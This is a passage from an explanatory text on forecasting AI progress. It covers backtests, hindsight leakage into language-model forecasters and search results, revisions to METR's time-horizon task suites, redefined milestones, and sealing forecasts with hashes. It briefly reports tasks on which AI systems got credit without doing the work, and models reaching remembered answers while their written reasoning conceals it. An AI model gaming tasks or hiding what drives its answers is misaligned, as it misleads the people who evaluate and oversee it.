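| Cybench | 66% | 82% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) | by February 2026 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) | by end of 2025 |

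The forecasts were more accurate on all three benchmarks than assuming no change from the best scores at the end of 2024. They missed by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, 16 points on Cybench and 0.40 on RE-Bench, while assuming no change would have missed by 9 points, 47 points and 0.52. The forecasts' average miss on the two percentage benchmarks was 11 points, not far from the 9.5 that the backtest suggested. Two benchmarks are too few to show that the backtest had measured the method's accuracy, and the RE-Bench result is hard to interpret because the forecast was for a basic setup and the score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven tasks.

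The predicted milestone dates were less accurate. Cybench scores passed 90% before the forecast's 95% interval began. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 35 challenges in the version that Anthropic runs. The predicted date for SWE-bench Verified was only about a month early, but progress did not follow the smooth curve used to predict it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February 2026, no better than the 2025 record, so the forecast would have looked much too fast at that point. Claude Mythos Preview then scored 93.9% on April 7, a rise that a commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* called a "huge discontinuous jump".

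Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low. Almost all their data came from systems that had improved mainly through more initial training, and reasoning models were just starting to improve in another way. They could not have measured how much difference this would make by backtesting on the older systems.

### Language models that have seen the outcome

It's hard to measure how much hindsight helped a trend study, because the analyst can't repeat the study without knowing what happened. Researchers can come closer to measuring it when the forecaster is a language model, because they can compare its forecasts of events from before and after the date its training data end.

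These forecasters give a probability $p$ that something will happen. Researchers usually grade each forecast with the *Brier score*, $(p-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

Some researchers have backtested language models by telling them to ignore everything after a chosen date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models with about 470 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The models' Brier scores, where lower is better, averaged 0.11 on questions that had resolved before their training data ended and 0.24 on later ones, barely better than always answering 50%. Human forecasters scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, so the newer questions were not much harder. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before January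 2023 closed just 48% of the gap between their two scores.

The most convincing comparison uses questions from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended that September, scored 0.204 (lower is better). DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of the year and could have included the answers, scored 0.136. DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions that were new to both, which suggests that its advantage on the 2024 questions came from exposure to the answers.

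Inspecting a model's reasoning does not solve the problem. Li and colleagues found that reasoning models broke the date rule in only 1.2% of their written explanations, but had a larger gap between old and new questions than other models (0.086 against 0.064). A model can apparently reach a remembered answer without mentioning anything forbidden in its explanation.

In *Fake Date Tests*, a Bank of Russia working paper, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) devised a check that needs no new events. They gave a model US figures from May 2005 for interest rates, economic growth and inflation, told it to use no other knowledge from after May 2002, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. A second prompt contained the same figures and rule but gave the date as February 2030. If the model follows the rule, the two prompts should produce the same spread of forecasts.

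They ran this test on three models for 80 quarterly dates, forecasting each of the three quantities and collecting 100 answers per prompt. Every model failed the test on every quantity, even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The forecasts differed most around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. When given the figures for November 2008, the models' answers usually described the start of a recession if the prompt gave the true date, but put more weight on inflation if it gave the date as 2030.

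The date itself might also change a model's forecasts. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by comparing forecasts for different future dates. The differences were mostly much smaller than in the main test, although a few of one model's forecasts varied about as much. Their method can show that a backtest is suspect, but it doesn't measure how much the leakage improves the score.

They also describe a subtler problem, which they call context bias. A language model's training data includes detailed accounts of the policy debates and news that led up to a past date, but nothing comparable for dates after its training. So even a model that used no knowledge of later events could do better in a backtest than in real use.

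The severity of leakage varies by subject. In the study by Li and colleagues, the instruction to ignore later events closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because training data contain so much about elections and wars. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, had GPT-5 predict the benchmark scores of two older models from descriptions of the tests. It was off by 14.7 points on results from 2023–2024 and 14.8 on results published after its training data ended. The errors may be so similar because a number in one table of a research paper is harder to memorise than the winner of an election. Not every backtest of a language model should be dismissed, but anyone who relies on one should compare the model's errors on results from before and after its training data ended.

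Hindsight can also leak into backtests of forecasts about AI research. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a walk-forward test on 52 research topics with 12 monthly cutoffs. At each cutoff, a model received only earlier papers and proposed five ideas, which another model compared with papers from roughly the next three months. With one way of summarising the earlier papers, the small model Qwen2.5-7B produced at least one match 95% of the time, against 76% for GPT-4.1. Its ideas were also broader, which makes them easier to match. The researchers acknowledge that a model given only earlier papers may still have seen the later ones in training.

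### Leaks through search and through the questions

A forecaster usually needs to look things up, and search engines let users exclude pages from after a given date, but these filters are unreliable. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested them on about 390 resolved questions, retrieving roughly 100 pages for each. At least one page contained major information from after the cutoff date for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one page gave away the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

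Later information can leak into older pages in several ways. A missile database first published in 2017 had been updated with launches up to 2023. An article from 2016 linked to news of a December 2023 launch, which settled the forecast question. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. An omission can also reveal an outcome, since a timeline of US–Iran conflict that runs to 2025 without mentioning a war shows that there was none by 2024.

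El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect by giving a model either clean pages or pages with major leaks. It scored 0.242 with the clean pages, almost the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with the leaky ones. For all 93 questions in this experiment, a Google search had revealed the answer, so the difference shows the effect of a leak when one occurs. The average effect across a whole backtest would be smaller. The same model also graded the pages for leaks. Its grades matched those of human reviewers exactly on 76% of a sample, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

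Even if leaky pages are removed, the ranking of search results can still leak hindsight. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that a search for "wuhan", limited to pages from before December 2018, gave prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only after the pandemic began. Today's search engine had in effect ranked pages from 2018 and earlier by what mattered later. AI forecasters introduce a similar bias when they backtest on the benchmarks that later became important.

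A backtest's questions can reveal their own answers, which Paleka and colleagues call *logical leakage*. Suppose a time traveller from 2035 asks whether we will find alien life before 2040 and promises to grade the answer immediately. The answer must be yes, because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2040. A backtest has the same flaw if researchers select questions that have already resolved without checking that each could have resolved either way by the time they selected it. For example, a test assembled today could include "Will an AI system score 90% on SWE-bench Verified before 2030?" only because the answer turned out to be yes, since the question would otherwise still be open.

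They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another had this flaw. Writing questions afterwards from news reports creates a related bias, since newspapers report what happened far more often than what didn't. One dataset included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly.

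### Questions that have not resolved

Researchers responded by building benchmarks from questions whose answers nobody knows yet. ForecastBench and FutureX, for example, collect forecasts from language models and score them once the outcomes are known. This rules out memorised outcomes, pages that leak the answer, and logical leakage. A model can still look up a prediction market and copy its odds, which would make a claim that it matches human forecasters circular.

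Language models' results look less impressive in live tournaments than in backtests. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that several papers have used backtests to claim that language models beat top human forecasters, and it questions those claims because of leakage. In live tournaments, professional forecasters beat the bots in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, with a statistically significant lead in three. The questions and models differed from those in the backtests, so leakage may not explain the whole discrepancy.

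Waiting for new questions to resolve is slow, so the forecasting company FutureSearch tests its systems on past questions using saved web pages. It saves between 10,000 and 20,000 pages per question before the outcome is known, then lets its systems search only those pages, which can't contain later news (*Backtesting with LLMs*). But the questions work only for models whose training ended before the outcomes were known. Paleka and colleagues warn that stated training dates can be wrong by a few months, and suggest treating a model's release date as the safe limit. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) instead offers a procedure for generating new backtests from recent dates, so that the outcomes can be too new for models to have learned.

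### Why failing a backtest is more informative than passing

A bad result in a backtest is more informative than a good one, because leakage and data snooping usually make a method look better than it is. The seismologists made the same point about fits to old data.

Suppose that in a clean backtest a good method passes 90% of the time and a bad one 10%. A pass then multiplies the odds that a method is good by 9, and a failure divides them by 9. If leakage lets bad methods pass half the time and leaves good ones unaffected, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.8, but a failure still divides them by 5. With this leakage, a method that had a 50% chance of being good before the test has a 64% chance after a pass and a 17% chance after a failure. These rates are invented, but whenever leakage mainly helps bad methods, it weakens the evidence from a pass more than the evidence from a failure.

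Epoch AI's study gives good reason to reject a single straight line for three measures of AI progress since 2023, but much less reason to trust any particular accelerating curve. Similarly, Pimpale and colleagues could reasonably discard a method with twice the error of the others, but their backtest could not show that Cybench scores would rise so quickly.

Rejecting a model because it did badly in a backtest can also be a mistake, because a backtest only covers the conditions of its own period. If Epoch AI had run the same comparison in early 2024, before reasoning models, an accelerating curve might well have done worse than the straight line. A forecaster who rejected the curve for that reason would have missed the acceleration that followed.

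## Moving targets: when the data, the test or the goal changes

Suppose that in June 2028 the counter on the sorting machine shows 31 parcels a minute, and a colleague opens the engineer's note and finds that she predicted 31. Her forecast seems exactly right. A week later, a technician finds that the counter has been registering some parcels twice and corrects the June figure to 28. Alternatively, the company might have replaced the counter with a camera that also detects very small parcels, and the camera shows 35. Or the managers might have decided to count padded envelopes as parcels, which makes the official figure 44. The engineer never changed her note, but whether her forecast came true now depends on other people's decisions.

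Her forecast has a *moving target*, a quantity or goal whose data, measuring instrument or definition changes between the forecast and its scoring. Freezing a forecast protects it much better from some of these changes than from others.

### Revised data

Most economic statistics are provisional at first, and statistical offices may revise them for months or years. A walk-forward backtest can therefore include hindsight even if the analyst cuts off the data at the right date. For example, the figure for March 1975 in today's database may differ from the one forecasters had that spring.

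In *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index* (1991), Diebold and Rudebusch tested how much this matters for the US index of leading economic indicators. The index combines monthly series that tend to turn before the wider economy does, such as new orders and building permits. Earlier studies had either measured how closely a forecasting equation fitted the whole sample, or fitted it to part of the sample and forecast the rest. Diebold and Rudebusch instead ran a walk-forward test on the index values available at each date, including provisional ones. Economists call this a *real-time* test.

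*Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index* (McGuckin and Ozyildirim, 2004) recounts that the index substantially improved forecasts of industrial production when tested on revised data, but that the improvement disappeared when the test used only the data available at the time.

The gap arises partly from routine corrections to the component series and partly because the index's compilers rebuilt it from time to time, dropping and adding components, changing the weights, and recalculating the index for past years. Suppose an index misses two of four recessions. After each miss, its compilers replace a component that stayed high with a series that happened to fall in time, then recalculate the history. The final version appears to signal all four recessions, although the versions forecasters had at the time signalled only two. A researcher who downloads the final version benefits from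 the compilers' hindsight and their search for better components, even without doing any searching.

In contrast to the 1991 result, *Real-time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011) reports that the index had significant real-time predictive ability for industrial production one to six months ahead between 1989 and 2009. The paper also criticises the popular half-measure of using real-time values of the index with final values of past production, a combination that no forecaster ever had. Using that combination makes the index look less useful than it was, probably because the revised production figures already contain information that forecasters at the time had to get from elsewhere.

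AI measurements get revised too. In February 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours. On March 3 it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent horizons, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours, although the model's results on the tasks hadn't changed. A January forecast that METR would measure a horizon above 13 hours by the end of February would have been judged correct on the last day of February and wrong a week later.

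A forecaster who freezes a prediction in December 2026 can't have used data corrections made in 2027. But the outcome can still be revised after the forecast, so the forecaster has to specify which release counts, for instance the first published figure or the figure one year later. Someone also has to keep the old releases. METR has published the data for both its original suite of tasks and the January 2026 version, so an analyst can fairly easily rerun a trend forecast with something close to the figures available in 2025.

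### METR replaces its tasks

METR calls its original suite Time Horizon 1.0 and the January 2026 version Time Horizon 1.1. The suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, changed the definition or human time of another 53, and left only 102 unchanged. It removed or repaired tasks mainly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring was faulty, or AI systems could easily get credit without doing the work. It also more than doubled the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, because, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less.

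At the same time, METR moved from its own testing software to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To measure the software's effect, it ran five systems on the old tasks using both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Much of these differences could be chance, since each estimate has a wide interval and only three tasks showed a statistically significant difference. METR attributes most of the changes in its estimates to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

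The new suite left the long-run doubling time almost unchanged but made recent progress look faster.

| Trend fitted to systems since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The agreement in the first row is less reassuring than it looks, because both trends use the same old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR did not re-measure systems from before 2023. These three points span more than three years at the start of the trend, so they have a large influence on its slope. For systems from 2023 onwards, where METR could compare the suites properly, the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

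The effect on a forecast can be large, even when the starting system and the forecasting rule stay the same. Suppose we start from GPT-5's horizon and extend the trend since 2023 for one year. The forecast is about 11 hours with the old figures (138 minutes, doubling every 165 days) and about 25 hours with the new ones (214 minutes, doubling every 131 days).

METR points out that the 131-day figure lies within the old suite's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, but explains that this is weak reassurance. The interval is meant to cover the variation from drawing an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks, so their results should agree more closely than that. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers the new suite better overall and accepts a slight change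 in what is measured.

### Seven months, four months, 3.6 months

In November 2026, METR changed the tasks again. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, describes new tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended. On the new tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public systems, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

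The sequence of METR's headline doubling times, from about 7 months to about 4 and then 3.6, does not by itself show that progress has steadily accelerated. The 7-month figure covers the period since 2019, and the 4-month figure covers the period since 2023. METR published both in January 2026, along with a figure of 89 days, or 2.9 months, for the period since 2024. Compared with that last figure, 3.6 months would be a slowdown. Epoch AI's walk-forward tests are better evidence of acceleration because they compared different curves on the same measure.

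Press reports made the comparison harder. Newsroom America and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, wrote that the original chart showed a doubling about every four months, but METR's original figure was about seven. Their readers would conclude that the pace had barely changed. Faisal also reported that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, which is usually about 40 hours, not 27.

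The levels are no easier to compare than the doubling times. The best horizon was about 12 hours in early 2026 and 27 hours nine months later, which is 1.2 doublings and implies a doubling time of nearly 8 months. At one doubling every 3.6 months, 12 hours should have grown to about 68 hours. If the 3.6-month rate held throughout, a system as good as the best one in February would have scored about 5 hours on the November tasks. Perhaps the new tasks are harder for AI than their human times suggest, or perhaps the 12-hour estimate was too high, but the two published levels aren't enough to decide between these explanations.

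The 12-hour estimate was imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or nearly 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. Cotra, who now works at METR, explains that the suite was nearly saturated. It had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. To find the task length at which a system fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the system fails, and few were left.

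Running the same tasks more often would not have helped much. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, an AI system either succeeded on every attempt at a task or failed on every attempt. If the attempts were independent, as METR assumes in its basic model, this would happen in only about 60% of cases. A sixth attempt at a task therefore adds much less information than a first attempt at a new one.

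However, measuring how long people take on new long tasks requires many hours of work. Timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than Kwa and colleagues needed for the whole original study. METR already estimates the times for most of its longest tasks, which is quicker, but errors in those estimates affect the same horizons that forecasters now care about.

The November update also divides the suite in a way that a forecaster in 2025 might not have anticipated. One of the open-ended tasks asked AI systems to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the designs useful. In another, the systems graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A forecast of "METR's time horizon" leaves unclear whether such tasks count. Including them could make progress look slower, even if the systems are improving at programming as fast as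 predicted.

### Linking an old scale to a new one

If enough systems have scores on both the old and the new version of a test, an analyst can try to convert one into the other. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried this as part of an audit of the public evidence up to August 12, 2026. The link has the form

$$g(\text{new score}) = \alpha + \beta\, g(\text{old score})$$

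where $g$ is the scale on which the analyst compares the scores. For time horizons, Costa used the logarithm to base 2, so $\beta$ is the number of doublings on the new suite that correspond to one doubling on the old. If $\beta$ is 1, the new suite multiplies every horizon by the same amount and leaves the doubling time alone.

For seven systems measured on both METR suites, Costa found a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that slope, a tenfold increase on the old suite would correspond to a 16-fold increase on the new one. The slope also fits METR's comparison of the two suites. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 that METR measured.

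However, forecasters should not use this slope to convert forecasts for current systems. METR's January announcement lists old and new estimates for seven systems, and the same regression on those pairs gives a slope of 1.26. Without the two versions of GPT-4, the slope falls to 1.03. The five remaining systems had horizons of about one to five hours, and their new estimates were much closer to a constant multiple of the old ones. Five systems are too few to establish that pattern, but the steeper slope depends heavily on the two GPT-4 versions, which had horizons under ten minutes. Nguyen and Fithian's alternative method also changes METR's estimates most for systems with horizons that short.

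Costa acknowledges that seven systems can show little. A sample that small has an 80% chance of detecting a departure from 1 only if it is about 0.25 or larger. Detecting a departure of 0.1 would take about 31 systems with a similar spread of scores. The regression also treats the old horizons as exactly known, although they were uncertain.

The choice of scale also matters. Costa linked MMLU to MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with different questions and more answer options, using six systems with scores on both. The slope was 0.98 using the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, 1.31 using plain percentages, and 1.98 using the logarithm of the percentage. An analyst could therefore report that the new test only shifts the scores or that it stretches them, depending on the scale, and few readers would notice that choice. Scales that account for the limits of 0% and 100% make more sense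 here, but Costa notes that this alone doesn't make any one of them correct.

The audit found other gaps that make it harder to correct for a change of instrument. Some forecasters, including Pimpale and colleagues in two of their methods, predict ability from the computing power used in training, so they need systems with public figures for both. Of the 62 systems Costa selected, 43 had an estimate of the computing power used in training and 26 had a METR horizon, but only seven had both. Developers of closed systems rarely disclose their computing power, and none of the closed systems from 2026 in the sample had an estimate. All 35 systems with downloadable weights had an estimate, but none had a horizon.

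Part of that last gap may come from the change of suite. Costa used horizons from the January 2026 suite, but according to METR's update log, it had measured several downloadable systems in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. When METR introduced the new suite, it re-measured only 14 of 33 systems. It left out the others because they were no longer publicly available, needed too much adaptation to the new software, or had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. This was a reasonable way to save effort, but it left fewer systems for comparing the old scale with the new.

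METR also supplied 52 of the 71 measurements and similar quantitative results in Costa's record, or 73%. He does not mean this as a criticism of METR, whose detailed documentation made his audit possible. But forecasters have little else to check against when METR changes its tasks. If two organisations had measured horizons independently for years, an analyst could see whether a jump in one series also appeared in the other.

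### Equal multiples, unequal steps

A longer suite raises a problem that even a perfect link between two versions would not solve, because an hour of human work may not mean the same thing in the new part of the scale. Nguyen and Fithian studied this by estimating the difficulty of each task from AI systems' results as well as from its human time. Their more detailed model uses a standard method from educational testing:

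$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha - \beta\theta)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $\alpha$ the ability of the AI system, and $\theta$ the difficulty of the task. The same $\beta$ applies to every system. METR's method in effect assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Nguyen and Fithian estimate the shape of that relationship from the data, requiring only that difficulty never falls as tasks get longer. They also allow tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty, and related tasks to be similar in difficulty.

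The resulting curve is the one with the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. To check that their flexible model wasn't just fitting chance patterns in the data, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their estimates beat the straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for most individual systems the difference was too small to be sure of. For the strongest systems, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

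On a flat stretch of the curve, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in time horizon. This looks like a burst of progress even if ability is growing at its usual pace. A steep stretch would look like a slowdown. The study finds no such stretches in the hours-long range that current systems have reached, but its data stop at tasks of about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that new, longer tasks will follow the same straight line.

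Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of general ability to fit METR's chart, and the two series were almost identical ($R^2 = 0.996$). The rescaled estimates matched METR's figures better than the time horizons from their model did. METR's figures may therefore work well as a score of ability but be less reliable as measures of hours of work. A forecaster could predict the score correctly and still be wrong about the length of job that an AI system can do.

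Very long tasks may also differ in kind from short ones. Cotra notes that a one-hour debugging job is hard to split between people, whereas a project of several months usually consists of smaller jobs that a team can share. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, so it would have to decide how much of a long project is one task. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR added that its tasks were all self-contained, while most months-long work requires collaboration. Different reasonable ways of extending the task suite could therefore produce quite different trends. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring long tasks by how many days a whole team would need. That might measure difficulty better, but it would change the measure again.

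### What freezing leaves undone

A forecaster can name Time Horizon 1.1 and a date in a frozen forecast, so nobody can later claim that the forecaster meant the November tasks. But the forecast can't be scored unless somebody runs the old suite on new systems, often after its owner has lost interest. The forecaster can name a substitute in a fallback clause, but then depends on how well the substitute matches the original.

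Running the old suite may not be enough, either. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours on Time Horizon 1.1 unreliable. If a forecaster froze a prediction that a system would reach 50 hours on that suite by December 2027, METR could keep every task, test every new system and still be unable to distinguish 50 hours from 30 or 100. Preserving a suite is most useful for testing forecasts well below its ceiling, and for running enough systems on both the old and new tasks to link the two sets of scores before the old tasks saturate. Costa recommends planning this overlap and choosing systems from across the old range of scores. METR's overlap in January was a by-product of deciding which systems were worth running again.

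This takes money and attention that METR could use for harder tasks. Harder tasks are clearly a better use of those resources for anyone who mainly wants to know what current systems can do. The old tasks matter mainly to people who want to know whether past forecasts were right.

### Redefined goals

Forecasters can change the goal of a forecast without making any new measurements. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, together with forecasts of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. To meet the definition, an AI company would have to be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it had human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. On average, those agents would have to complete the coding work involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

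In its model of December 2025, the group instead forecast an "automated coder", an AI system that can do all of an AI project's coding and so replace its entire coding staff. This definition doesn't require 30-fold speed or set a 5% limit on computing power. A system that did all the coding at five times the best engineer's speed could be an automated coder without being a superhuman coder. The new milestone is probably easier to reach for that reason, although replacing the whole staff means that few tasks, if any, can still need people.

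The group's published medians for these milestones therefore refer to different events. Suppose a forecaster expects an automated coder in early 2029 and a superhuman coder in the middle of 2030. If she publishes the later date in April and the earlier one in December, her median seems to have moved more than a year earlier, although she hasn't changed her mind. If she had instead come to expect both milestones 15 months later, the change of definition would hide almost all of that shift.

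Forecasters can have good reasons to redefine a milestone. The new one may be simpler to explain, or closer to what matters for the speed of AI research. They can keep their record comparable by giving medians for both milestones on the day they switch. Readers can then see how much of the change comes from the definition and how much from new beliefs. This takes little effort and, unlike an overlap between two benchmarks, requires no testing.

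Freezing works well for the earlier forecasts, because their wording is on record and nobody can honestly score them by the arrival of an automated coder instead. But someone still has to check whether the event they describe has happened, perhaps years after the forecasters stopped using their term for it. That means finding out how fast a company's AI agents work compared with its best engineer, and how many of them the company could run on a twentieth of its computing power.

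## What a forecast must fix in advance, and how it is sealed

The engineer cannot change the number on her note, but "31 parcels a minute in June 2028" still leaves her plenty of room to argue that she was right. She could pick the day in June when the machine came closest to 31. If a camera has replaced the counter, she could choose whichever instrument gives the closer figure. To prevent this, she has to fix eight things when she makes the forecast.

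| What to fix | Loophole it closes | The engineer's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Reading the words differently afterwards | "The machine will average 31 parcels a minute during working hours" |
| Date | Saying "not yet" for ever | "From 1 to 30 June 2028" |
| Measure and version | Switching to another instrument or definition | "On the counter in use in December 2026, leaving out padded envelopes" |
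| Data source | Choosing between the first and the corrected figure | "The first monthly total in the operations log" |
| Judge | Marking one's own work | "The warehouse's safety officer decides" |
| Scoring rule | Choosing the most flattering measure of success | "My error is the gap between 31 and the count, and the baseline is no change from 24" |
| Rule for updates | Swapping in a better number just before the deadline | "I may add forecasts with new dates, but this one still counts" |
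| Full list of forecasts | Showing only the best one | "This is one of three forecasts I have made for June 2028" |

Wording a claim about AI so that it settles the awkward cases is a job in itself. The scoring rule also needs care, because a bad one rewards forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a tournament scores entrants by the gap between their probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If she answers 70%, her expected score is $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7$, or 0.42. If she answers 100%, it is 0.30, which is better because lower scores win. The Brier score squares the gap, and that removes the temptation. An honest 70% now has an expected score of 0.21, against 0.30 for claiming certainty. If $q$ is the forecaster's real belief and $p$ is what she reports, her expected Brier score is

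$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $p$ equals $q$. Statisticians call a rule with this property *proper*. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, chose the Brier score for a competition between AI forecasters for this reason. They rejected trading profit as a measure because it also depends on the timing and size of an agent's bets.

Forecasters can even fix in advance the sentences they will write about their results. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) tests whether a language model improves forecasts, partly by using official notices. If more than half of any improvement comes at times without notices, its protocol requires the authors to write that the content of the notices cannot explain the improvement.

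An update rule must let forecasters correct mistakes without letting them erase a bad forecast. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) shows how this can work. On March 6, 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, the researchers registered predictions about its behaviour. After the release, they made their simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on April 20. They changed the predicted values but kept the categories, measurement period, hypotheses, scoring rule and statistical tests. They first looked at the outcomes on April 21.

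The new predictions are weaker evidence than the March ones, because the system was already in use and readers have to trust that nobody on the team had looked. But both sets are dated, so readers can tell them apart. If the researchers had overwritten the March file, readers would have had no reason to ask about the change.

### Proving the date

The simplest way to date a forecast is to publish it. Readers can then object to vague wording while there is still time to fix it. But authors can often edit or delete their posts, so a careful forecaster also saves a copy in a web archive.

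A registry is harder to tamper with. The Open Science Framework (OSF), where the GPT-5.4 researchers filed their predictions, stores a dated copy and keeps later versions separate. Medical researchers use ClinicalTrials.gov in the same way. *Preregistration* means filing a prediction or an analysis plan in a dated record before the data exist, or before anyone on the project has seen them.

Many AI researchers use version control instead. Git, the usual software, records a date for every saved version of a file, but the date comes from the author's own computer, whose clock the author can change. A hosting site such as GitHub separately records when the file arrived. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) discloses that it relies on GitHub's record. The author meant to deposit a copy of one registration elsewhere but never did, so GitHub's clock is the only one outside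 the author's control. An AI assistant prepared the text and tagged it on the author's instruction. The author read the final version only after the experiment had run, so even if the date is sound, the author committed to the plan before reading its final version.

A forecaster can also give the text to a custodian, as the engineer did with her colleague. The custodian can keep the forecast hidden and count how many the forecaster has handed over, but readers have to trust the custodian on both points.

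A record on the forecaster's own machine proves little to outsiders. The electricity study froze its protocol on its authors' own computers on October 13, 2026. It had planned to test the protocol on future prices but switched to a recent period to meet a deadline. All five price spikes in that period had already happened, and the prices were public. The study says its safeguard was that the authors did not read those prices before the final freeze, and that the evidence for this is their own records. It is therefore a careful backtest rather than a frozen forecast.

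### Sealing a forecast with a hash

Forecasters sometimes want to prove when they made a forecast without revealing it. A company might want to keep its forecast from competitors, or a tournament might want to stop entrants from copying each other. A *sealed forecast* stays hidden until someone scores it. Forecasters can seal one without a custodian by using a *cryptographic hash function*, a public procedure that turns any text into a short code called a digest.

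SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a digest of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same digest, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. The engineer would use it like this:

1. She writes the forecast in a file, including all eight items from the table.
2. She adds a *salt*, which is a long string of random characters.
3. She runs the file through SHA-256 and gets a digest.
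4. She publishes the digest somewhere with an independent clock, such as a registry, and keeps the file private.
5. After June 2028, she publishes the file, including the salt.
6. Anyone can run the file through SHA-256 and compare the result with the digest she published. If they match, she hasn't changed the text.

The salt prevents guessing. Without it, a rival who knew how the engineer phrased her forecasts could compute the digest for every number from 1 to 100 in well under a second and see which one matched. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use a 32-byte salt, which has about $10^{77}$ possible values, far too many to try.

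To cheat, the engineer would need two files with different forecasts but the same digest. With SHA-256, finding such a pair should take about $2^{128}$ attempts, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second.

A hash only shows that the text hasn't changed since the forecaster published the digest. The date must come from another source, so the electricity study's hash doesn't help much. Foresight Arena gets the date from a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Its AI agents forecast yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Before each round's deadline, an agent submits one digest computed from its probabilities, the round number and a salt. After the deadline, it reveals the probabilities and the salt, and a program on the blockchain checks them against the digest.

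None of this stops a forecaster from sealing many contradictory forecasts. With 41 digests, the engineer can cover every whole number from 20 to 60, then open only the correct one in June 2028. The other 40 will look like random characters.

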